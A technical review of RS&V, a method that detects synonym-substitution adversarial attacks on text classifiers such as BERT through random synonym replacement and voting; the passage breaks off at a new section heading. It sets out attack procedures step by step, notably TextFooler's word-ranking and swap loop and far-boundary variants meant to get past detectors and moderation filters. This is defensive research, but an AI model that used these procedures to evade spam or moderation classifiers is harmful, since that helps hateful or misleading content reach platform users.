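# Detecting textual adversarial examples by random synonym substitution and voting

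## Synonym-substitution attacks and the detector's task

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Attackers can often make it misclassify a text by replacing a few words with synonyms, even though a human reader would still put the text in its original class. One way to detect these altered texts is to substitute synonyms again, this time at random, and check whether the classifier's label changes. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) introduces a detector based on this idea, called RS&V.

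Social media platforms still depend on text classifiers to find hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and people who post such material have an incentive to find wordings that evade them. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects recent measurements of how much attacks degrade spam filters and moderation classifiers. In one, word-level changes cut a misinformation classifier's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%. In another, synonym replacement reduced a detector of machine-generated text to about chance performance. New attacks keep appearing. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve misleading texts, a method used in this field since at least 2018.

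### What makes a text adversarial

For each input a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. If a review gets logits of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probabilities are about 95% and 5%, and the label is "positive". An attacker who can see the probabilities can tell after every change whether the text has moved closer to the wrong class, while an attacker who sees only the label can't tell until it changes.

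Write F(x) for the label that the victim classifier, the one under attack, gives to a text x. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, count an altered text x′ as adversarial when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets. Wang and colleagues compare the new label with the true label instead of with F(x). The two versions agree whenever the classifier had the original right, and that is the case of interest, since a spammer whose message already gets through has no need to reword it. A text that nobody has altered to fool the classifier is benign, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

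*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used software library of attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the same classifier rate the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

The similarity condition is the weak point of the definition, because software has to estimate it. An attack is invalid if the true label changes along with the predicted one. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender, where replacing "she" with "he" changes both the prediction and the correct answer. Researchers therefore ask people to label samples of the altered texts. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot,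 Sharma and colleagues showed 100 adversarial film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment.

### The attack loop

Most synonym-substitution attacks treat the classifier as a black box. The attacker can submit texts and read off the probabilities, but has no access to the model's parameters or training data. TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, is a good specimen of the usual procedure:

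1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. The size of the fall is the word's importance: I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w), with an extra term if the deletion alone changes the label. Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
2. Take the most important word and list up to 50 synonyms for it. Keep those with the same part of speech that leave the sentence similar enough in meaning.
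3. Put each remaining synonym into the text and query the classifier. If any of them flips the label, choose the one that preserves the meaning best, and stop.
4. If none does, keep the swap that lowers the probability of the correct class the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

Each swap stays in place while the attacker tests the next one, so the final combination of words is fitted to one classifier. Long texts need few changes. Jin and colleagues attacked a classifier based on BERT, a pre-trained language model, on IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries per review.

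Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. On AG's News, a collection of short news items in four topics, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. Changing the same share of words, chosen at random, left accuracy at 80.8%.

### Seven attacks and where their synonyms come from

Wang and colleagues tested RS&V against TextFooler and four other attacks. All five replace words with synonyms, but they use different search methods and different sources of synonyms.

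TextFooler takes its synonyms from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Ordinary embeddings also place antonyms near each other, so the attack uses a "counter-fitted" version, adjusted to make near neighbours synonyms. The genetic algorithm (GA) of Alzantot and colleagues also uses counter-fitted embeddings, and filters the candidates with a language model that scores how well each fits its context. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly combines pairs of them, selecting mainly those with the highest probability for the wrong class, and changes further words.

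*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS attack. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and substitutes them greedily. It orders the words by a score that combines each word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the model's probability for the correct label. The original attack also swaps named entities, but the TextAttack version omits this step because it requires the full dataset and the true labels.

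Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimization (PSO), which moves each candidate text towards the best version it has reached and the best version reached by the whole group. They take synonyms from HowNet, a database that describes each word meaning using basic units from a set of about 2,000. Two words can replace each other if each has a sense described by the same units.

The hard-label attack (HLA) from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) uses only the predicted label. It replaces random words with neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings until the label flips, restores as many original words as it can, and then runs a genetic search for the wrongly labelled version closest in meaning to the original.

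A more elaborate search does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared a genetic algorithm with a simpler beam search, which extends the eight best partial rewrites at each step. The genetic algorithm used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons but had the higher success rate in only one. The source of the synonyms may matter more than the search method to a detector that substitutes words itself. RS&V draws on WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings, the same kinds of source that every attack in its study except PSO uses.

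Two further attacks, BAE and BERT-Attack, replace those sources with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, to find replacements that suit the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the difference with "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list that ignores context may offer "broke" for "poor", where a choice that uses context would be "terrible". BAE hides a word and uses the model's predictions to replace it, and it can also insert new words. BERT-Attack, introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), leaves the word visible so that the suggestions stay closer to its meaning. The model's suggestions aren't always synonyms, since "bad" can also replace "good" in "the food was good", so BAE checks sentence similarity and BERT-Attack removes antonyms in sentiment tasks.

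Garg and Ramakrishnan also had people judge the texts, and their results for TextFooler are less favorable than those in the TextFooler paper. Across three sentiment datasets, the judges gave the right sentiment for 90 to 96% of the original texts but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's. Some attacks that benchmarks count as successful have therefore probably changed the text's meaning. A detector that does not restore the original label of such a text has not clearly made a mistake.

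### Where detection fits among the defences

Some defences change the classifier itself. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. This can take a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy on benign texts. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier against TextFooler and raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on benign texts fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

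Input transformation leaves the classifier unchanged and rewrites every text before classification to try to remove any adversarial wording. Chai and colleagues, for instance, have a large language model produce several paraphrases of each post, then average the classifier's probabilities over the post and its paraphrases. They do not separately judge whether the post was an attack.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the detector's task as a function D that returns 1 for an adversarial text and 0 for a benign one. In practice, detection can resemble transformation, because RS&V also rewrites its input. But RS&V uses the rewritten copies to test the original label, and keeps that label if the copies' combined vote agrees with it.

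The operator of the system then has to decide what to do with a flagged text. It can reject the text, pass it to a human moderator, or let the software correct the label. For the last option Wang and colleagues pair the detector D with a corrector E:

final label = F(x) if D(x) = 0, and E(x) if D(x) = 1

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the system handles flagged text. Human review takes some of a moderator's time, while automatic rejection blocks an innocent message. Automatic correction introduces an error if the classifier had labeled the benign text correctly, but it may fix the label if the classifier had misclassified the text.

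### Measuring a detector

Researchers test detectors by running a mix of adversarial and benign texts through the system and counting four outcomes: adversarial texts flagged (TP) or missed (FN), and benign texts flagged (FP) or passed (TN). They calculate the usual measures from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of adversarial texts that the detector flags |
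| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign texts that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged texts that are adversarial |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | Harmonic mean of the two, low if either is low |

Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test set. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% reaches 90% precision and 90% F1 on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign texts. If only 100 texts in 10,000 are adversarial, the same detector flags 90 of them along with 990 benign ones, so precision falls to about 8% and F1 to about 15%. A high F1 on an evenly mixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the workload in a moderation queue where attacks are rare.

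Many detectors give each text a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Zhu and colleagues also report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, which is easier to compare with what an operator would tolerate.

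RS&V also corrects labels. Wang and colleagues measure this by the share of texts that have the right label after the detector has run, which they call detection accuracy. Restored accuracy is a clearer name, because the figure depends on the classifier as much as on the detector. It can be much lower than F1. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, a convolutional network with RS&V averages an F1 of 92.8% over the five attacks but a restored accuracy of 62.5%. Most of the shortfall from 100% was present before any attack, since the network labels only 69.5% of the benign texts correctly.

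### What the attacker knows

All of these figures also depend on which system the attacker searched against. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation, and earlier studies often didn't specify which they used. In a static evaluation, researchers generate one set of adversarial texts against the original classifier and reuse it for every defence. In a targeted evaluation, they rerun the attack against each defended model.

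For detectors, the static test corresponds to an unaware attacker, who targets only the classifier and does not know there is a detector. The targeted test corresponds to an aware attacker, who searches for a wording that gets past both the classifier and the detector. This test is much harder for the detector, since the attacker keeps searching after a wording is caught. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work on detecting adversarial texts had considered only the unaware attacker; they tested RS&V against both.

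## Why random substitution tends to undo an attack

RS&V builds on Wang and colleagues' view of a synonym-substitution attack as a search for a "replacement sequence", a particular set of swaps that together mislead the classifier. Each swap influences the effect of the others. If the attack depends on the whole set, a defender who changes some of the swaps can break it without knowing which words the attacker changed.

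A benign text should be less sensitive to random substitution. Nobody chose its words to exploit one classifier's weaknesses, and a news item about football, for example, usually contains several words that indicate its topic.

### The masking and synonym experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a Word-CNN, a convolutional network that works on word embeddings. They randomly sampled 1,000 AG's News texts that the network had classified correctly and attacked them with TextFooler. Then they replaced a growing share of random words in both the benign and the adversarial versions with "UNK", the token for an unknown word, and classified the results. With 40% of the words replaced, accuracy on the benign texts was still above 90%, and about half of the adversarial texts had returned to their correct label.

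Masking at this rate seldom removes every swapped word, unless the attack swapped only one. If a text contains three swapped words and each has an independent 40% chance of being masked, at least one is masked in 78% of cases (1 − 0.6³), but all three are masked in only 6% (0.4³). If most of the texts had several swaps, removing some of them must often have been enough to undo the attack.

Masks also delete words that the classifier needs, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with random synonyms. Synonyms recovered more of the adversarial texts than masks did and kept accuracy on benign texts high across the range of substitution rates, probably because a synonym preserves much of the original word's evidence for the correct class.

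Wang and colleagues take both results as confirmation of their hypothesis. The results show that random substitution undoes many attacks, which is enough for a detector to work, but they are much weaker evidence that this happens because the swaps interact.

### Texts that stop just past the boundary

A simpler explanation involves the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier is evenly split between its two leading classes. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the text just across this boundary, so a small change may be enough to push it back.

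An example from Wang and colleagues fits this account. The Word-CNN classified a news item about a browser security flaw as science and technology with 99.0% confidence. After TextFooler changed several words, the network labelled it world news, but with only 54.2% confidence. DISP, an older detector designed to reconstruct the original words, then changed "other" to "the" and "warn" to "said". Neither change restored the original wording, but the network again labelled the item science and technology, with 56.6% confidence.

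A toy calculation shows why the masking experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. A benign text has a margin of +1.0, and an attacker swaps three words.

| | Swaps interact | Small effects that add | Large effects that add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one swap alone | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
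| Effect of any two | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Effect of all three | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Margin after undoing one swap | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Undoing one swap restores the label when the swaps interact, and also when three small effects add up, because the attack has only just crossed the boundary. The label stays wrong only when the effects are large. Even then, an attacker who stopped at the first flip would have made just two swaps, for a margin of −0.6, and undoing either one would bring the margin back to +0.2.

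If an attack stops as soon as the label changes, and the effects of its word swaps add up, this kind of recovery is likely. The label was still correct before the last swap, so undoing that swap must restore it. Undoing any other swap with at least as large an effect must also restore it.

Separating the explanations would require classifying the text with every combination of the attacker's swaps, which is eight versions for three swaps, and comparing the margins. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy after random masking, which does not provide this information.

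### Evidence on whether the swaps interact

Many attacks replace only one word, so the replacement has no others to interact with. In *CHECKHARD*, Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) counted the changed words in adversarial texts that the PWWS attack had produced against a convolutional network. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, 49.7% of the adversarial texts had one changed word and 30.9% had two. Even on IMDB, where the reviews are much longer, 35.9% had only one. A single replacement may still depend on the unaltered words around it, but that is a different claim from the one about replacement sequences. These counts come from one attack on one type of classifier, and TextFooler on AG's News may well need more replacements.

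An example in the same paper suggests why a random synonym works even when it does not restore the original word. PWWS turned "A warm, funny, engaging film" into "A warm, laughable, charter film", which the network rated as negative. With "laughable" already in place, the attack had also tried replacing "engaging" with "engage" and "pursue", but the network still rated both versions as positive. The attacker searched for a harmful word and "charter" was the exception, so a defender who replaces it with a random synonym will probably land on a harmless one. Replacing "film", which the attack had not changed, with "movie", "show" or "footage" left the label negative.

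There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that swaps usually work only in combination. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied f(S), the highest score for the wrong class that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. They proved that, under certain conditions, f is submodular for a simplified word-level convolutional network without dropout or softmax layers. Submodular means that

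f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y) whenever X is a subset of Y.

In other words, changing a word never helps the attacker more after other changes than it would without them. The interacting swaps in the toy case do the opposite, since the third swap has an effect of 0.2 on its own but 0.8 after the other two. The proof covers an idealised version of the Word-CNN, so it does not rule out such interactions in real classifiers. But greedy attacks choose each swap by its immediate effect, so they would struggle if most of the damage appeared only once all the swaps were made. In practice, they succeed very often.

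### Instability across the whole text

If adversarial texts lie close to the boundary, their labels should be easy to flip by changing one word. In *VoteTRANS*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023) checked this on 500 texts from AG's News and IMDB, half original and half altered by PWWS. They replaced each word with its synonyms, one at a time, and recorded how often the network's label changed. The rate for the most sensitive word in a text was usually higher for the adversarial texts.

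In a few exceptions, substitution changes the label of the original text more easily than that of the attacked one. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly classified the review sentence "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" as negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements made it positive. The attacked version read "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes", and only 1 of 42 replacements changed its label. Distance from the decision boundary explains this, since the original was close to the boundary and the attack moved it farther away. A theory about broken replacement sequences can't explain why the original was so fragile, because the original contained no replacements. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found such fragile originals in only 4.4% of the test texts in this set of short reviews and 1.2% in IMDB.

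Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, looked inside the classifier instead of at its labels. They represented each text by a vector e(x), the average of the model's final-layer outputs, then masked one word at a time and measured how far the vector turned:

sensitivity = 1 − cos(e(x), e(x with the word masked))

They did this for up to 20 words in every text, across 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two language models. When they chose the words by gradients, which estimate how much each word affects the prediction, the mean sensitivity was 0.014 for benign texts and 0.028 for adversarial ones. Choosing words at random gave 0.013 and 0.026. Averaged over all the ways of choosing words, adversarial texts shifted 1.89 times as much as benign ones, and they were less stable in 88.9% of the experiments.

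The result for random words suggests that the instability extends beyond the words the attacker changed, which would help explain why a defender can substitute words without knowing which ones those are. But an AG's News text has about 38 words, so a random choice of 20 covers about half of it and will often include a changed word. A cleaner test would mask only words the attacker left alone. In the example Tuck and Verma print, the instability is concentrated in the changed word. Masking "terrible", which the attacker swapped in, shifts the vector by 0.028, compared with 0.010 and 0.012 for the two neighbouring words they test.

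The vector can also shift without the label changing. Tuck and Verma assume that adversarial texts lie near decision boundaries, and interpret the shifts as a sign of the resulting instability. They masked one word at a time, so their measurements can't show whether two swaps reinforce each other.

### Adversarial texts far from the boundary

The boundary explanation makes a prediction that researchers can test. If random changes undo attacks only because the attacks stop early, an attacker could defeat the method by continuing to search after the label flips. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, produced such "far-boundary" texts by adding one condition to the usual definition:

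p(F(x′) | x′) ≥ τ

The left-hand side is the classifier's probability for the wrong label. τ is 0.9 for three datasets and 0.7 for the fourth, chosen so that the classifier's average confidence would be about the same on adversarial texts as on ordinary ones. In one example, the regular attack replaced "rock" with "trembles" in a post about American football, and the classifier chose the wrong label with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised its confidence to 95%.

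The extra distance lowered TextFooler's success rate only slightly. Against BERT on AG's News, the rate fell from 81.4% to 77.4%, and the average number of queries rose from 334 to 366. On SST-2, the success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%. Human raters found that the far-boundary texts from three attacks preserved the meaning almost as well as the regular ones, scoring 3.90 against 3.96 out of 5 on SST-2.

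Yin and colleagues then compared detectors on both kinds of text. One simply flagged predictions with low confidence, which is a direct test of closeness to the boundary. Another used random masking. It made N masked copies x₁, …, x_N of each text and averaged how much probability they took away from the original label y:

score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − p(y | xᵢ))

The table gives detection rates for TextFooler against BERT at a false alarm rate of 10%.

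| Dataset | Low confidence: regular | Low confidence: far-boundary | Random masking: regular | Random masking: far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.2% | 82.0% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| SST-2 | 64.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% | 55.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 73.9% | 66.0% | 76.3% | 70.1% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 56.7% | 26.8% | 59.6% | 31.6% |

On the first three datasets, random masking kept most of its effectiveness against texts that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The difference between random masking and the low-confidence detector was larger with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On AG's News, the low-confidence detector fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while random masking fell only from 95.9% to 88.4%. Stopping just past the boundary is therefore a large part of the explanation, but not all of it, because random changes also undo many adversarial texts that the classifier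 mislabels with high confidence.

This could mean that the words interact, since a label that depends on a precise combination of words could be both confident and easy to disturb. It could also mean that the wrong label rests on a few words with large separate effects, while the evidence in a benign text is spread over more words. Yin and colleagues did not measure the swaps separately, so their results fit either explanation.

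SNLI is the clear exception. Its task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the attack altered only one of them, which averaged eight words. Yin and colleagues suggest that random masking doesn't produce sensible variants for such a task. In a sentence this short, masking one word can easily change the correct answer in a benign example too.

Yin and colleagues did not test RS&V, and these figures do not transfer directly to it. Their masking detector responds to any fall in probability, whereas RS&V flags a text only if the combined vote produces a different label. A drop from 95% to 60% would raise the masking detector's score but leave RS&V's result unchanged. RS&V's detection performance should therefore fall more against far-boundary attacks than random masking's did, although synonyms may disrupt attacks more effectively than masks do.

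The VoteTRANS study comes closer, because its detector also votes on labels after synonym substitution. Nguyen-Son and colleagues required PWWS to reach at least 90% confidence against a convolutional network on AG's News. The detector's F1 was 79.2%, compared with more than 95% in the ordinary test, while a rival detector based on changes in the logits dropped to 25.0%. But PWWS produced only 19 adversarial texts at that confidence, so 79.2% is a rough estimate. The small number also suggests that reaching higher confidence is difficult for some attacks.

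How far an attack pushes a text past the decision boundary depends on the attacker's goal. *HQA-Attack* (2024) restores original words after the label has flipped to improve the text's quality, and describes this as moving back towards the boundary. An attacker who prepares texts on a stand-in model has reason to move further from it. According to *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), a text that only just flips the stand-in's label may fail on the real target, so its method steers towards the class farthest from the original. Earlier attacks also produced high-confidence errors. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced a character-level attack, 90% of the adversarial texts made from the Enron spam dataset received a wrong label with over 0.9 confidence.

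Some attacks also resist random substitution because they change what the text means. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel SST-2 texts that the BAE attack had altered. Of the texts their full detector missed, 59.7% now had the opposite sentiment, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed text, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". Replacing "bad" with random synonyms will mostly leave that sentence negative.

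## How the substituted copies are made

A random synonym can undo an attack only if the detector picks an attacked word and has a harmless replacement for it. Both depend on the first half of the RS&V algorithm, which Wang and colleagues originally released under the title *Randomized Substitution and Vote for Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2021). It takes a text of n words and produces k altered copies:

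1. Look up a synonym set S(w) for each word w.
2. Exempt the stop words, which are the most frequent words in the training data. They stay unchanged in every copy.
3. Draw n·p of the remaining words at random, where p is the substitution rate.
4. Replace each drawn word w with a random member of S(w).
5. Go back to the original text and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are k copies.

Because every copy starts from the original text, a bad replacement in one copy does not carry over to the next.

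The draw in step 3 does not depend on how much each word influences the classifier. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a similar detector with a parameter that raised the chance of replacing influential words, which are the words attackers target. F1 improved as the parameter approached zero, and it was highest when every word had the same chance of being replaced.

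### The synonym set

RS&V builds each word's synonym set by combining its synonyms in WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning, with at most six of its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, a widely used kind of word embedding.

Ordinary word embeddings, including raw GloVe vectors, place antonyms close together because words such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" occur in nearly identical contexts. A detector that swapped one for the other could reverse the meaning of a benign review and raise a false alarm. RS&V therefore uses vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, a procedure that Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues developed to separate synonyms from antonyms (*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, 2016).

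Counter-fitting starts from finished vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos(u, w), where u and w are their vectors, and shifts the vectors to reduce the sum of three costs:

- Each antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − d). The cost reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles.
- Each synonym pair costs d, so the cost reaches zero only when the vectors point in the same direction.
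- Each pair of words that were originally within 0.2 of each other costs max(0, d_new − d_old). This keeps existing neighbours from drifting apart without a reason.

Suppose an antonym pair and a synonym pair both start with a cosine of 0.7, which is a distance of 0.3. The antonyms cost 0.7 and the synonyms 0.3, so the procedure pushes the antonyms apart and pulls the synonyms together. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and a full run took less than two minutes on a laptop. These are the nearest neighbours of three words in the GloVe vectors before and after:

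| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

After counter-fitting, the antonyms are gone, but not every remaining neighbour can replace the original word. "Afford" cannot replace "expensive", and "BBC" is related to "British" but does not mean the same thing. Counter-fitting raised the correlation between the GloVe vectors and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity. In a similar test on another set of vectors, it corrected "south" and "north" but left "groom" and "bride" too close together.

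WordNet adds synonyms that the vectors may lack, because Mrkšić and colleagues took only antonyms from WordNet and drew their synonym pairs from a database of paraphrases.

### Why frequent words are exempt

Very common words are hard to replace without changing the meaning of the text. WordNet lists "tin" as a synonym of "can" and "testament" as a synonym of "will", which is right for the nouns but wrong for the far more common auxiliary verbs. Replacing such words would damage the copies and do little against an attack, since attackers rarely change function words.

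RS&V chooses its stop words by their frequency in the classifier's training data instead of using a fixed list. The list therefore varies with the dataset, and for film reviews it will probably include words such as "film" and "movie" as well as "the" and "of". The setting s controls how many of the most frequent words are exempt from substitution. Wang and colleagues give s as 2%, but elsewhere in the paper they give 5 for IMDB, so both are worth testing when reproducing the detector.

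The exemption weakens detection if the attacker's replacement is a common word, because that word then stays in every copy. A larger s makes this problem worse, but attacks that search synonym lists often end up with unusual words, which limits it.

### How many words change

The published substitution rates are 80% for IMDB and 60% for AG's News and Yahoo! Answers. These rates are shares of the whole text, but RS&V draws the words only from those that are not exempt. An eligible word's chance of replacement, q, is therefore higher than p. If h is the share of the text that consists of stop words, then

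q = min(1, p / (1 − h)).

The cap of 1 is needed because n·p can exceed the number of eligible words.

| Share of exempt words (h) | q when p = 60% | q when p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% | 89% |
| 20% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 86% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

With the published settings, q may be at or near 100% most of the time. The 2% is most naturally read as a share of the distinct words in the training data, since "the" alone makes up more than 2% of English text. Zipf's law is a rule of thumb that the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. It implies that the top 1,000 words, or 2%, of a 50,000-word vocabulary make up about 66% of running text. A 38-word AG's News item would then have about 13 eligible words, while a 60% rate would require replacing 23. RS&V would replace all 13 in every copy, so the copies would differ only in their synonyms.

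This is a rough estimate, and real vocabularies depart from Zipf's law. But if it is approximately right, raising p above about 34% has no effect, and the detector changes much less of the text than the nominal 60% or 80%. Recording how many words change in each copy would test this.

Other methods avoid the ambiguity by defining the replacement rate over eligible words only. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tests whether detectors still recognise machine-written texts after alteration. It replaces a share p of the words that are not stop words. The lexicon-based detector gives each of these words an independent chance of replacement.

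### The chance that an attack survives

Suppose the attacker swapped in m words, all of them eligible for replacement, and each is replaced independently with probability q. A copy then contains all m of the attacker's words with probability (1 − q)^m and none of them with probability q^m.

| Attacked words (m) | All remain, q = 60% | All disappear, q = 60% | All remain, q = 80% | All disappear, q = 80% |
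|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 4% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 13% | 0.2% | 41% |

At q = 60%, a four-word attack almost never survives intact, but RS&V usually leaves some of it in place, with an average of 1.6 of the four words remaining in each copy. One-word attacks are the hardest to disrupt because they survive in 40% of copies, and about half of the PWWS attacks on SST-2 described earlier changed only one word.

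The formula is slightly pessimistic. RS&V draws a fixed number of words, so missing one attacked word makes it more likely to hit the next. If it replaces 18 of 30 eligible words, the chance of missing all four attacked words is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) = 1.8%,

compared with 2.6% under independence. At q = 100% the chance is zero for any number of words, provided that each attacked word has at least one synonym. A word with an empty synonym set survives at any rate.

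Replacing an attacked word seldom restores the original. If the original is one of eight words in the synonym set, a copy made at q = 60% contains the original with probability 0.6 × 1/8, or 7.5%. The method therefore relies on most of the other synonyms being harmless too.

### Choosing the two settings

Wang and colleagues tested a range of values for both p and s. The algorithm determines what happens at the extremes of p. At p = 0, every copy is identical to the input, so the detector flags nothing. Once RS&V has replaced every eligible word, raising p further has no effect. Between these extremes, raising p replaces more of the attacker's words but also more of the words that support the correct label.

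The stop-word setting, s, has a similar trade-off. At s = 0, the detector replaces auxiliaries and prepositions as well as other words. If s is very large, most of the attacker's words are exempt and the copies barely differ from the input. The best values of both settings therefore lie between the extremes. The settings also interact, because a larger s lowers the value of p above which further increases have no effect.

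The best replacement rate also depends on how much each replacement changes the text's meaning. The lexicon-based detector, which inserts unrelated words, usually worked best with a 33% chance of replacing each eligible word. Synonyms preserve more of the meaning, so a detector that uses them can replace more words.

### What the choice of synonyms decides

Attackers search a wider range of synonyms than RS&V does. OpenAttack, a software toolkit for attacks on text, takes up to 50 neighbours from counter-fitted vectors by default, against at most six for RS&V. If an attacker's word is the thirtieth-nearest neighbour of the original, the original may not be among the six nearest neighbours of the attacker's word. A shared source still helps the detector, because any word the attacker took from it will also have neighbours there. Attackers still use counter-fitted vectors. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026),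 an attack on models that combine images and text, uses them because masked language models score a replacement only by its context and can suggest words with a different meaning.

RS&V has more trouble with attacks whose words come from a masked language model. Moraliyage, Kulawardana and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients*, tested RS&V on three datasets. These are its F1 scores with BERT as the victim classifier:

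| Dataset | Average length | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 227 words | 84% | 90% | 65% |
| AG's News | 38 words | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| SST-2 | 19 words | 50% | 58% | 33% |

BAE was the hardest of the three attacks for RS&V to detect on every dataset, and also with two other classifiers. This is probably because BAE sometimes changes the meaning of the text, as when it turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen", and synonyms of the new word then support the new label.

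Scores on SST-2 were the lowest for every attack and every classifier. A 19-word sentence has few words eligible for substitution, and one of them may carry most of the sentiment. A poor replacement for that word can outweigh the rest of the copy, whereas a long review has many other words that indicate the right class. One-word attacks are also common in short texts and are the most likely to still work after random substitution. The results aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

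RS&V often picks poor replacements because it looks up words without considering their sense. WordNet lists both "works" and "flora" as synonyms of "plant", so RS&V can turn a news item about a factory into one about vegetation. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it replaced "puts" with "blue". Such errors do little harm if they push the classifier in different directions in different copies, but they can distort the vote if most of a word's synonyms belong to the wrong sense.

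The replacements may not need to be synonyms. The lexicon-based detector replaces words with random words from the classifier's training data. Across two sentiment datasets, three classifiers and three attacks, it restored the correct label for 83.7% of adversarial texts, compared with 75.7% for RS&V. However, RS&V did better on the Yelp reviews, and the comparison used a synonym list built for that study, so its version of RS&V may be weaker than the original. Random replacement may also work less well for classifying news by topic, because a random word is often neutral in sentiment but a word such as "striker" or "senate" is evidence for a particular topic.

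### Replacements from language models

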